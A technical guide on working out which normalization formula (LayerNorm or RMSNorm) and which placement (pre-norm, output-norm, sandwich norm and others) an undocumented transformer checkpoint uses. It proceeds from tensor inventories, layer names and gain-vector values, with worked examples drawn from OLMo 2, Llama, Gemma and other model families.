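# How to identify the type and placement of normalization in an undocumented transformer checkpoint

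## What normalization layers compute and where they can sit

A transformer checkpoint is a file that stores a model's trained weights as named arrays, or tensors. A separate configuration file and the program that runs the model determine how those arrays are used, including the number of attention heads, the activation function and the normalization. Normalization rescales a vector of intermediate values, or activations, to a standard size. Model builders choose among several formulas for it and several places to put it, and the same weights give different predictions under different choices. Anyone who has a checkpoint without its configuration must infer these choices from other evidence.

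### The block and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of d numbers; d is 4096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The model then repeatedly adds to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

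Two kinds of module, or sublayer, do the adding. Attention carries information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, takes dot products between one token's query and the keys of the tokens up to that point, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A block usually holds one attention sublayer followed by one MLP, and Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write it as two updates. With x for the stream, they are:

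x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

OLMo 2 has 32 to 64 of these blocks, depending on the model's size. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

A reading matrix is a weight matrix that takes its input from the stream. These are the query, key and value projections in attention, and the gate and up-projection matrices in the MLP of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A writing matrix produces the output that the sublayer adds to the stream. These are the output projection in attention and the down-projection in the MLP.

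### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Nothing in the two updates controls the size of x, and very large activations make training unstable. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed a remedy that works on one vector at a time. An earlier technique, batch normalization, took its statistics across a batch of training examples. LayerNorm takes them across the entries of a single vector, so it performs the same computation in training and in use:

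LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the d entries, σ² is their mean squared deviation from μ, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors of length d. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its size as about 10⁻⁵. Because ε is set in the code, not learned, the weights normally don't include it.

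Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and that subtracting the mean did little. They dropped the subtraction and divided by the root mean square (RMS) of the entries. With the ε that implementations add, their formula reads:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of x² + ε)

RMSNorm usually omits the bias as well. Zhang and Sennrich found that it gave results comparable to LayerNorm's and reduced running time by 7 to 64%, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since become the common choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* even says that all modern language models use it. It is therefore a sensible first guess for a recent checkpoint, but its popularity is not evidence about any particular one.

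LayerNorm and RMSNorm can return quite different results for the same input. Consider x = (9, 1, 3, 3), with every gain equal to 1, the bias equal to 0, and ε ignored. The mean is 4, the deviations are (5, −3, −1, −1), and their squares average 9, so LayerNorm divides the deviations by 3 and returns (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The squares of the original entries average 25, so RMSNorm divides the entries by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). Both results have an RMS of 1, but the LayerNorm result has a mean of 0 and the RMSNorm result has a mean of 0.8. The last three entries also have opposite signs in the two results.

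With a gain of (2, 1, 1, 0.5), LayerNorm gives (3.33, −1, −0.33, −0.17) and RMSNorm gives (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3). A bias of 1 on the third entry would raise LayerNorm's −0.33 to 0.67. The two formulas agree exactly for every zero-mean vector, as Zhang and Sennrich note, so they would have given the same result for the input (5, −3, −1, −1).

For a vector of this size, an ε of 10⁻⁵ changes the output by less than one part in a million. The effect is larger for small vectors. If the RMS is 0.01, the mean square is 0.0001, so adding ε increases it by 10% and shrinks the output by about 5%. Token embeddings can start out nearly that small. OLMo 2, for example, draws all its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.

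Either formula also works without learned parameters. The OLMo models before OLMo 2 used such a "non-parametric" LayerNorm, which adds no tensors to the checkpoint.

### Where the normalization goes

In the table below, F stands for a sublayer and N for either formula. Each N normally has a gain vector of its own.

| Placement | Update | What the sublayer reads | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
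| Post-norm | x ← N(x + F(x)) | the stream, already normalized | raw output, after which N rescales the whole sum |
| Pre-norm | x ← x + F(N(x)) | a normalized copy | raw output |
| Output-norm | x ← x + N(F(x)) | the raw stream | normalized output |
| Sandwich norm | x ← x + N₂(F(N₁(x))) | a normalized copy | normalized output |
| Parallel block (pre-norm) | x ← x + Attention(N(x)) + MLP(N(x)) | a normalized copy of the same x for both | the sum of two raw outputs |

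The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023), a paper on growing small models into larger ones, lists Google's text encoder BERT as another post-norm model, OpenAI's GPT as pre-norm, and the image model Swin Transformer V2 as output-norm. Pre-norm became the standard because it trains more stably. In its usual form, which *MXNorm* (2026) describes, each block applies one RMSNorm directly before the query, key and value projections and another directly before the MLP's input and gate projections. Both normalize a temporary copy of the residual stream and leave the stream itself unchanged, so its magnitude can grow from block to block.

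Training can diverge with the standard pre-norm placement, which explains why some recent checkpoints depart from it. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, using five random seeds per design. At the largest size, three of the five pre-norm runs diverged, while all five runs with normalization on both sides of each sublayer finished.

In a parallel block, the MLP takes the same x as attention, so it doesn't receive the output of that block's attention sublayer. Some parallel models share one normalization between the two sublayers, and others give each its own gain.

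Published equations do not always settle which design a model has. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives two versions of the second half of the OLMo 2 block. In its architecture overview, the term added is RMSNorm(MLP(x)), where x is the input to the whole block, which taken literally describes a parallel block. In a later passage, the term is RMSNorm(MLP(h)), where h is the stream after attention, which makes the block sequential. The sequential version is almost certainly right, because the later passage compares it with the sequential equations of the previous OLMo and presents the location of the normalization as the difference.

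The names are even more misleading. Output-norm alone is called "reordered norm" in the OLMo 2 report and "res-post-norm" in *LEMON*. Kim and colleagues coined "Peri-LN" for normalization on both the input and the output of a sublayer, which the table calls sandwich norm. They give Google's Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples and say that both use the same strategy. Gemma 2 does normalize both sides, but OLMo 2 normalizes only outputs, according to its developers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), an interpretability paper that analyzes OLMo's activations, describes OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 the same way. Kan and colleagues repeat Kim and colleagues' grouping and add Gemma 3 to it.

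In an appendix, Kim and colleagues justify classifying OLMo 2 as "Peri-LN" by noting that it also normalizes its queries and keys, which they see as serving the same role as normalizing the input. This analogy covers only part of the block, because the value projection and the entire MLP still read the raw stream. OLMo 2 therefore has one normalization around each sublayer, rather than the two that "Peri-LN" implies if taken literally.

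### Normalizations outside the main pattern

Query-key normalization is applied inside attention to keep the dot products from becoming too large, and it can be combined with any of the placements above. Given the attention sublayer's input u, the model computes N(W_Q u) and N(W_K u), each with its own gain, before taking dot products. It does not normalize the values. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a full-width version, which computes one RMS over the queries of all heads together, from a per-head version, which computes one for each head.

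A builder could also divide each query and key by its length. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) compares this method, which fixes the length at 1, with RMSNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. For a head 128 numbers wide, RMSNorm produces a length of about 11.3 before the gain is applied. The developers of OLMo 2 report that neither output-norm nor query-key normalization worked well alone, but using both made training gradients less prone to spikes.

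In pre-norm, output-norm and sandwich-norm models, the stream leaving the last block is unnormalized, so these models apply one final norm between that block and the unembedding matrix. A post-norm model doesn't need one because its last sublayer already ends in a normalization. The final norm removes any overall scale. *GeoNorm* (2026) uses this fact in its analysis of pre-norm, where dividing the stream after k layers by √(k+1) does not change the final normalized output.

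Some models also normalize the embeddings before the first block. Kim and colleagues include this embedding norm in their definition of Peri-LN and found that it lowered training loss slightly, with a larger effect in smaller models. In a post-norm model without an embedding norm, the first attention sublayer is the only sublayer that receives an unnormalized input.

### Folding, and what no test can recover

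A gain vector and the reading matrix behind it are two linear steps in a row, and one matrix can do the work of both. Write x̂ for the vector after division by the RMS, W for the reading matrix, and diag(γ) for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal:

W(γ ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(γ)) x̂ = W′x̂

Folding means storing W′ in place of W and setting the gain to 1, which leaves the output unchanged for every input. With the earlier values x̂ = (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) and γ = (2, 1, 1, 0.5), let one row of W be (1, 2, 0, 4). Applying the gain and then the row gives 3.6 + 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 5.2. The folded row is (2, 2, 0, 2), and applying it directly to x̂ also gives 5.2.

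*Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) folds the normalization layer's scale into the weight matrix W of the layer that reads its output, to save memory in training. LayerNorm's bias β can be folded in too, by adding Wβ to the reading layer's bias. *LLM Inference Acceleration via Efficient Operation Fusion* (2025) also writes the subtraction of the mean as a matrix, so that everything except the division by the standard deviation can be folded into W.

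Whether a gain folds depends on where it sits. Pre-norm gains do, provided that every matrix reading from that normalization takes the same factor. The gain of the final norm folds into the unembedding matrix, unless the model uses that matrix for its embeddings as well. An output-norm gain does not fold, because its result goes straight into the stream and because the division by the RMS separates it from the writing matrix in front of it. Nor does a post-norm gain inside the network, whose result feeds both the next reading matrix and the stream. (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* speaks of "folding" an output-norm, but there it means rescaling each component's contribution at one fixed token. The factor changes with the token, so nobody could store it in the weights.)

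If every gain in a checkpoint equals 1, its builders may have folded the gains or trained without any. Both can produce the same stored numbers and the same function, in which case no test can tell them apart.

A model's outputs can't always be used to tell whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, proved that adjusting the weights once to keep the residual stream's mean at zero turns a pre-norm LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with identical outputs, and that the conversion also works in reverse. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extended the idea to other architectures. Using their algorithm, they found that RMSNorm can replace every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT and two other model families. Post-norm models may need an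 extra centring step, because the gain and bias can make the stream's mean nonzero again.

The formula still matters, because LayerNorm with one set of weights is equivalent to RMSNorm with an adjusted set. Applying the wrong formula to unadjusted weights produces different vectors, as it did for (9, 1, 3, 3). Tests can identify the function that a checkpoint is supposed to compute, but it may be impossible to recover the code its builders trained it with. Someone who only wants to run the model or study its internals doesn't need that code.

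A pre-norm model's function also doesn't determine the scale of its residual stream. Multiplying the embeddings and all the matrices and biases that write to the stream by ten makes the stream ten times larger everywhere, but each normalization divides the factor out again. If the unembedding matrix is separate from the embeddings, the predictions stay the same apart from the small effect of ε. The absolute size of the stream therefore means little, and comparing its size between layers is more informative.

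The evidence on placement is stronger. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that the pre-norm and post-norm formulas are not equivalent, and no simple rescaling of the weights converts one into the other.

### What the investigator has in hand

Without running the model, an investigator can list the tensors with their names and shapes, read the values in the gain vectors, and check whether the columns of the matrices that write to the residual stream average to zero. Measuring the residual stream requires running the model, and the code that runs it must already put a normalization somewhere. If someone writes pre-norm code for a checkpoint that is really output-norm, the tensors can still fit and the program can run without an error, because both designs can have two gain vectors of length d per block. The measured growth of the residual stream would then not describe the model that was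 trained. To test the assumed placement, the investigator can run several candidate designs on ordinary text and compare how well each predicts the next token.

Someone who has the original program, perhaps in compiled form, and can copy out intermediate vectors avoids the circularity. They can directly measure the growth of the residual stream, its mean at each layer, the size of each sublayer's output, and the lengths of queries and keys. The program has to run the model correctly, though, and a third party's port may itself contain a guess. Some libraries also return the last layer's stream *after* the final norm, which can make a pre-norm model look as if its stream collapsed at the end.

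None of these tests can be run on outputs alone, such as the replies of a model behind a web service. If the service returns complete logit vectors, though, they still give some evidence. The outputs of RMSNorm and LayerNorm both lie on ellipsoids, but RMSNorm's can extend in all d directions, while LayerNorm's loses one because the mean is subtracted. Differences between the logit vectors of many prompts should therefore span up to d dimensions under RMSNorm and at most d − 1 under LayerNorm. A count of 4095 where the natural width would be 4096 points to LayerNorm, or to a model that someone converted from it. The count reflects only the final norm, so it can't show where norms sit inside the blocks. Recorded outputs are far more useful to someone who also has the weights and can check whether a candidate implementation reproduces them to within rounding error.

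## Listing the small tensors in the checkpoint

In a model with d = 4096, a normalization layer's gain vector holds 4096 numbers, while a square attention matrix holds almost 17 million. Gain vectors are therefore easy to spot in a list of tensor shapes, and counting them is the least demanding test available. The count distinguishes some placements, but pre-norm and output-norm can produce the same set of tensors.

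### Taking the inventory

The investigator can list the small tensors without loading the weights. In safetensors, a common format for open checkpoints, every file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that traces which base model a checkpoint descends from, and the tool starts by fetching only these headers, which take up a few kilobytes. After reading the header, the investigator can take the inventory in five steps.

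1. Find d. One side of the embedding matrix is the vocabulary size and the other is normally d. The query projection is a poor guide. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give d = 3072 for their largest model, but its 48 query heads are 128 wide each, or 6144 in total.
2. List every one-dimensional tensor with its length and block number, including tensors that hold a single number. Look also for two-dimensional arrays with one side equal to the number of blocks. Some training programs, such as Google's MaxText, can stack the same gain from many blocks into one array.
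3. Check how many sublayers a numbered block holds, by looking at its large matrices.
4. Match each linear-layer bias to its matrix. The bias is as long as the matrix's output and usually shares its name, so `o_proj.bias` goes with `o_proj.weight`. The vectors of length d left over are mostly gains and the biases of LayerNorm.
5. List the vectors outside the blocks: next to the embeddings, after the last block, and in any prediction head.

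The third step matters more than it used to because the number of sublayers per block now varies between models. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's reference collection of open-weight designs, lists 108 layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: 12 with attention, 48 with Mamba-2 (a recurrent substitute for attention) and 48 with a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts, or MoE, replaces the single MLP with many small ones and a router that picks a few for each token. Each of the 108 layers is a single sublayer, so one gain per numbered layer corresponds to two per ordinary block. Meituan's newest LongCat model, by contrast, has two attention sublayers in each of its 38 blocks. It is therefore safer to compare models by gains per sublayer than by gains per block.

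BERT-base illustrates the fourth step. It has d = 768, and each block contains ten one-dimensional tensors, nine of them 768 long. Five of the nine are biases for the query, key, value and attention output projections and the second MLP matrix, which all have outputs of width 768. The other four are the gains and biases of two LayerNorms. Without names, these four could equally be the gains of four norms without biases, and the investigator would have to check the values, since gains usually start training at 1 and biases at 0. A Llama block has only two one-dimensional tensors, both gains.

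Newer models contain other small tensors, and their lengths usually give them away.

| Length | Likely role |
|---|---|
| d | norm gain or norm bias; bias of a writing matrix; sometimes a query or key gain that covers all heads |
| combined width of the query or key heads, or width of the MLP | bias of a reading matrix |
| width of one head | query or key gain |
| narrow side of a factored attention matrix | gain on a compressed query or key-value vector |
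| number of query heads | learned attention sinks |
| number of experts | bias that the router adds when it chooses experts |
| 1 | single-number gain, or a factor that scales a whole block's output |

Attention sinks are extra scores that let a head put its weight on no token. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models store them as learned numbers, and that both gpt-oss and GLM-4.5 keep biases in attention. The compressed vectors belong to multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that saves memory by storing a short summary of the keys and values.

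Small tensors with different roles can have the same length. Trinity Nano, the smallest model in Arcee's family, has 128 routed experts and heads 128 wide, so its router bias is as long as a query or key gain. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save space, can also add tensors that the original model never had. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the loading code for OLMo 2 skips the extra biases found in checkpoints made with the quantization method GPTQ, which could otherwise suggest a different model. Quantization can also give a writing matrix a vector of d per-channel scales, which can be mistaken for a normalization gain.

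Multimodal checkpoints contain a second set of blocks for images. In *Gemma4Backbone model*, Keras' documentation for its own implementation of Google's Gemma 4, the image encoder uses the same type of decoder block as the text model, and the example configuration makes the image blocks 1024 wide and the text blocks 2048. Only blocks with the text model's width belong in the count. An unusual block at the end of the text model is often a multi-token-prediction module, which drafts several tokens ahead and tends to have extra norms.

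### From the count to candidate designs

The table assumes blocks with one attention sublayer and one MLP. "Final norm" means a separate gain of width d after the last block.

| Gains of width d per block | Final norm | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | norms without parameters; norms with single-number gains; gains that someone folded and then deleted |
| one | yes | parallel block whose attention and MLP share one pre-norm |
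| two | yes | pre-norm; output-norm; parallel block with two pre-norms; less often, post-norm with an extra norm in the prediction head |
| two | no | post-norm; less often, pre-norm or output-norm with the final gain folded away |
| three | yes | pre-norm or output-norm, plus a query gain of length d and a shorter key gain |
| four | yes | sandwich norm; pre-norm or output-norm, plus query and key gains of length d |
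| four | no | double-norm, which normalizes each sublayer's input and then the sum; less often, sandwich norm with the final gain folded away |
| any number, each with a bias | either | LayerNorm in any of these placements |
| any number, none with a bias | either | RMSNorm, or LayerNorm built without a bias |

Two gains per block is a very common result and the least informative one. A sublayer's input, its output, and the sum of its output with the stream all have width d, so a gain for any of them is a vector of d numbers. The header doesn't record where the program applies that gain. Llama and OLMo 2 both have two such gains per block and one after the last block, but Llama is pre-norm and OLMo 2 is output-norm.

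Pre-norm and output-norm models need a final norm and post-norm models don't, so checking for one narrows the options somewhat. If the checkpoint has two gains per block and no gain after the last block, post-norm is the first design to try. The main alternative is a pre-norm or output-norm model whose final gain someone folded into a separate unembedding matrix. If there is a final norm, post-norm is unlikely, but the list fits pre-norm and output-norm equally well.

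The count also doesn't show whether all blocks place their norms the same way. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi et al., 2026) compares its method with mix-norm, which uses post-norm in the first blocks and pre-norm in the rest. A mix-norm model has two gains in every block and would normally have a final norm because it ends in pre-norm blocks, so it looks exactly like Llama in the inventory.

Four gains per block usually indicate sandwich norm. Sirovatka and colleagues describe this placement for Trinity, along with a final RMSNorm and linear layers without biases. Trinity Large has 60 blocks, so the inventory should contain 60 × 4 + 1 = 241 vectors of length 3072. A different total would mean that the file isn't plain Trinity Large or the investigator has misclassified a tensor.

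OLMo 2 is the important false positive for sandwich norm. In vLLM's code, its query gain has length d, and so does its key gain when the model has as many key heads as query heads. This is true of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 blocks. Its file therefore holds 32 × 4 + 1 = 129 vectors of length 4096, as many as a sandwich-norm model of that size, although only two of the four in each block act on a sublayer's output. The 32-billion-parameter model has fewer key heads, so its key gain is shorter and each block has only three vectors of length d. Tensor names like `q_norm` and `k_norm` resolve the ambiguity. Without them, the 7B inventory fits at least three designs: sandwich norm, pre-norm with full-width query-key normalization (as in Ai2's earlier OLMoE), and output-norm with full-width query-key normalization.

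Double-norm also gives four gains per block. Trochelmann and colleagues attribute it to a 2026 method called KEEL and write it as

y = LN(x + F(LN(x)))

where F is the sublayer and LN is LayerNorm. The second normalization seems redundant, since the next sublayer begins by normalizing the stream again. Trochelmann and colleagues explain that it lets the model learn separate scales for the stream and for the sublayer's input. As with post-norm, a final norm is unnecessary, and its absence would be the main clue in the inventory.

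### Models that don't fit the usual pattern

A bias next to every gain is good evidence of LayerNorm, because RMSNorm normally has none. A missing bias is much weaker evidence of RMSNorm, because Cohere's Command R subtracts the mean as LayerNorm does but stores only a gain. Command R is also a parallel model with one norm per block, so an investigator who expects two gains per block and takes the missing bias to mean RMSNorm would get both the placement and the formula wrong. The first OLMo models use a parameter-free LayerNorm, which stores no tensors, so a checkpoint without norm tensors may still come from a model with normalization. A parameter-free norm is the better guess in that case, because large transformers aren't routinely trained on the plain updates x ← x + F(x).

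KiteNorm doesn't leave a vector of width d either. It uses double-norm, with four normalizations per block, and each normalization has a scalar gain and a scalar bias. Each block therefore has eight one-element tensors, and a script that skips small tensors would miss all of them.

Models in the same family can place normalization differently. Meta's OPT models are pre-norm except for the 350-million-parameter version, which is post-norm. The inventory gives a strong hint of this, because OPT-350m lacks the final norm that the other OPT models have. The rule for finding d also fails for OPT-350m, because its embeddings are 512 wide and an extra matrix projects them into a stream of width 1024. Every OPT block uses the name `final_layer_norm` for the MLP sublayer's gain, and the pre-norm versions also use it for the true final norm, one level higher and outside the numbered layers.

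A norm near the output may belong to a prediction head rather than being the usual final norm. BERT, for example, has post-norm blocks and a LayerNorm on the embeddings, and checkpoints that include its prediction head have another LayerNorm just before the unembedding matrix. An extra square matrix and an activation function come before this second LayerNorm, so finding that matrix in the list identifies the arrangement. An embedding norm alone is weak evidence of where the blocks place their norms, since Kim and colleagues also use one in their sandwich-norm design.

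Some vectors of width d are not gains, even though they have the same shape. In the normalized transformer, or nGPT, two learned vectors per block control how far the residual stream moves toward each sublayer's output. The model then rescales the stream to a fixed length without any gain. Raschka lists a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from October 2026 that uses these updates. Someone who only counts vectors could mistake it for a Llama model, which has two gain vectors per block.

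### What the tensor names are worth

The very common name `post_attention_layernorm` has two meanings, so it isn't enough to tell pre-norm from output-norm. Each Llama block has an `input_layernorm` and a `post_attention_layernorm`, and a layer list for Llama 3.2 1B on Hugging Face includes the latter for all 16 blocks. Here, "post-attention" means that the norm runs after the attention sublayer has finished, and it normalizes the input of the MLP.

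In Gemma 2, `post_attention_layernorm` is the norm on attention's output. A copy of vLLM's Gemma 2 code on Hugging Face creates both this norm and a `pre_feedforward_layernorm` in each block, and the second would be pointless if the first already normalized the MLP's input. OLMo 2 follows Gemma's usage. Its vLLM code passes the unnormalized residual stream to attention, applies `post_attention_layernorm` to the result and then adds it to the stream. It handles the MLP the same way, with `post_feedforward_layernorm`. The same code also runs OLMo 3. The 2025 GLM-4 models normalize both places in one block, using `post_attention_layernorm` for the MLP's input and `post_self_attn_layernorm` for attention's output.

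The best name to look for is `pre_feedforward_layernorm`, which has only one sensible reading. A `post_feedforward_layernorm` is strong evidence of some normalization on the output side. A `post_attention_layernorm` beside an `input_layernorm`, with no other norm in the block, suggests pre-norm, but only if whoever converted the checkpoint chose the names carefully. When developers added OLMo 2 to Hugging Face's Transformers library, they first reused the names of Llama's two pre-norms for OLMo 2's output norms. They later renamed both "to reflect their ops better", according to the commit history on SemanticDiff. A private port that skipped this step would still use pre-norm names for its output norms.

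Documentation is no more reliable than names, so when sources disagree, the code that actually runs should take precedence. The layer description in *modeling olmo2* from EasyDeL, a JAX library for training and running models, puts normalization before each OLMo 2 sublayer, with `post_attention_layernorm` in front of the MLP. Hugging Face's Transformers documentation puts it after the attention and feed-forward layers, which matches vLLM's working code. But the comment at the top of vLLM's OLMo 2 block gives the pre-norm formula MLP(LN(x + Attention(LN(x)))), a few lines above code that normalizes after each sublayer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* also records a correction to its drawing of OLMo 2's norms, dated May 2026.

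Interpretability software may rename the norms again. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* maps OLMo 2's two output norms to `ln1` and `ln2`, which in pre-norm models are the names of the norms before attention and before the MLP. The input of `ln1` is therefore the residual stream in Llama but attention's output in OLMo 2. The module also calls the architecture "post-norm", which means a different placement in this report.

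### Which families use which design in late 2026

A checkpoint with no configuration often comes from a well-known family, so its inventory can be compared with the small tensors expected for that family. The table covers the main open-weight families as of early December 2026.

| Family | Recent releases | Placement | Gains of width d per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4, April to June 2026 | sandwich norm | four; seven in MoE blocks, plus a router scale |
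| Trinity (Arcee) | Trinity Large, January 2026 | sandwich norm | four |
| Muse (Meta) | Muse Glimmer 30B, August 2026 | sandwich norm | four |
| Kolibri (Aleph Alpha) | Kolibri-1, October 2026 | sandwich norm | four |
| OLMo (Ai2) | OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | output-norm | two, plus wide query and key gains |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3.5, February 2026; Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | pre-norm | two |
| Command (Cohere) | Command A+, May 2026 | parallel block | one, if it follows Command R |
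| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026; V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | pre-norm inside hyper-connections | two, plus mixing weights |
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2, June 2026; GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | pre-norm; hyper-connections in 5.3-Flash | two, plus mixing weights in 5.3-Flash |

Code or a technical report confirms the rows for Gemma, Trinity and OLMo. For Qwen3.5, the course page *Chapter 9 · Full transformer block* shows a norm before each sublayer and a residual stream that bypasses both unchanged. This includes the many blocks that use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Qwen3.8 27B has the same mix of linear and ordinary attention, so it probably has the same norms. The gallery gives no tensor lists and mentions norm placement for only some models, so the counts for Cohere, DeepSeek and GLM are expected values based on their block designs. Raschka also warns in *Inside the LLM Architecture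 Gallery* that the diagrams leave out many implementation choices.

Gemma 4 has the most complicated inventory in the table. Its ordinary blocks have the four expected gains. Its MoE blocks run an always-active MLP and routed experts side by side, and MaxText's code adds three more gains there. The router normalizes its input without a gain but then multiplies it by a learned vector of length d, which brings the block's total to eight vectors of that length. Every Gemma 4 block, with or without experts, also has a one-element tensor that multiplies the entire stream at the end of the block. An implementation that left out this tensor would still load and run, but its stream would have the wrong magnitude from the first block onward unless the tensor's value happened to be 1.

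Hyper-connections also add small tensors to the checkpoint. A model that uses them keeps several residual streams for each token, four in V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Before each sublayer, it combines the streams into a single vector of width d. Afterwards, it distributes the sublayer's output among the streams and mixes them with each other. Each sublayer's norm still has one gain of length d, so there are still two per block. The new tensors hold the weights for combining, distributing and mixing. With four streams, a full set for one sublayer has 4 weights for combining the streams, 4 for distributing the output and 16 for mixing, or 24 in total. If the model computes these weights afresh for every token, the checkpoint also contains small projection matrices, and possibly a gain of length 4d for normalizing all four streams together. Arrays with a dimension of 4, 16, 24 or 4d in every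 block are a sign of hyper-connections.

Hyper-connections are spreading. Raschka's gallery also lists them for Tencent's Hy4 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four gated residual branches. Google's Gemma 3n used AltUp, an earlier scheme with a similar purpose. According to vLLM, AltUp predicts each layer's output before the layer runs and corrects the prediction afterward. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals, in which later layers take a learned weighted average over the outputs of earlier groups of layers. If a layer stores the query for that average as a vector of length d, it will look like another gain. In all of these models, norm placement describes only what happens around a sublayer, so an investigator who reconstructs a single ordinary residual stream will have the wrong model even if every norm is in the right place.

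When the inventory matches a known family, the next step is to check whether the checkpoint descends from one of that family's published models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a sample of the checkpoint's weights, plus all of its gains and biases, with those of 37 base models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about two minutes. In a test on real models whose developers had documented their origin, it picked the correct parent in all 13 cases where one existed. The test was small, but a clear match would be better evidence of placement than any tensor name, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change where the norms are placed. A model trained from scratch has no parent, even if its tensor shapes match Llama's exactly.

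## Reading the values of the gain vectors

When the inventory leaves several placements open, the investigator can read the values in the gain vectors. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only 80,640 gains in a Llama-style model with 1.03 billion parameters, so reading them all takes seconds. The values rarely identify a placement by themselves. They are more useful for showing how the file stores its gains and whether someone has folded them. In models with four gain vectors per block, they can also hint at which vectors act on a sublayer's output.

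### What to compute

Each position in the block has its own series of gains. In Llama, the gains before attention form one series and the gains before the MLP another, and mixing the two would hide most of the patterns described below.

| Statistic | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Mean of the entries | whether the stored values lie around 1, around 0 or at some small positive number |
| Spread, and share of negative entries | folded or frozen gains (no spread); zero-centred storage (many negative entries) |
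| Extreme coordinates | coordinates that the model suppresses or amplifies in every block |
| Trend of the mean over depth | how the model adjusts its sublayers from the first block to the last |
| Similarity between layers, or between models | gradual change with depth; a shared ancestor |

For the last row, the investigator should subtract each vector's mean before comparing. Gains are mostly positive, which gives even unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. If two independent vectors both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. Subtracting the means brings it close to 0.

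### Gains rise with depth in most models

The widest survey of gain values dates from October 2026. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pretrained models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the mean and the upper percentiles of the MLP gains rise almost steadily from block to block. The direction of the gain vector changes too. Srivastava and Kanan mapped the vectors with multidimensional scaling, which places similar vectors close together on a plane, and successive blocks traced an arc of about 143°. (This is an angle on the map. Two vectors with only positive entries can't be more than 90° apart.)

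About 99% of the gain coordinates follow the same rising curve through the network, so a single number per block describes most of the pattern. The change in direction comes from the other 1%, or roughly 40 of the 4096 coordinates. Some of these rise in the attention norm while they fall in the MLP norm. Others stay near zero in both norms of every block, including coordinate 1415, where Llama 2 7B also has some of its largest activations. A near-zero gain there keeps those activations from dominating the sublayers' input.

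Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as a code for each block's depth. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, offer a more mundane explanation. If 64 sublayers have each added an independent vector of length 1 to the stream, the stream's length is about √64 = 8, and the next sublayer needs an output of about that length to have a comparable effect. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters slightly at every step, keeps the matrices small, so the larger outputs probably come from larger gains. In their trained pre-norm model, the gains and the stream's length both grew with depth but were only slightly correlated.

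The trend also appears in small translation models. In *Transformers without Tears*, Nguyen and Salazar (2019) trained pre-norm models with a single learned number in place of each gain vector. That number rose with depth in most types of sublayer, most clearly in the decoder, the half of the model that produces the translation.

A rising gain would be a useful test if only one placement produced it, but the survey found the same trend in three.

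| Placement | Models | MLP gains | Attention gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Llama 1, 2 and 3, Mistral, Qwen3, gpt-oss, Pythia, Phi-2 | clear change with depth, though Phi-2's is clear only in direction | no clear trend |
| Pre-norm | Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 7B | no clear trend | no clear trend |
| Sandwich norm | Gemma 2 9B, GLM-4 9B | clear at input and output, stronger at output | weak |
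| Output-norm | OLMo 2 7B and 13B | clear change with depth | weak or unclear |

The inventory often can't distinguish Llama from OLMo 2, and their gain values look alike too. The absence of a trend is no more informative, since three pre-norm models lack one. The survey also provides no evidence about post-norm models such as BERT, because the only models it labels "Post-Norm" are the two OLMo 2 models.

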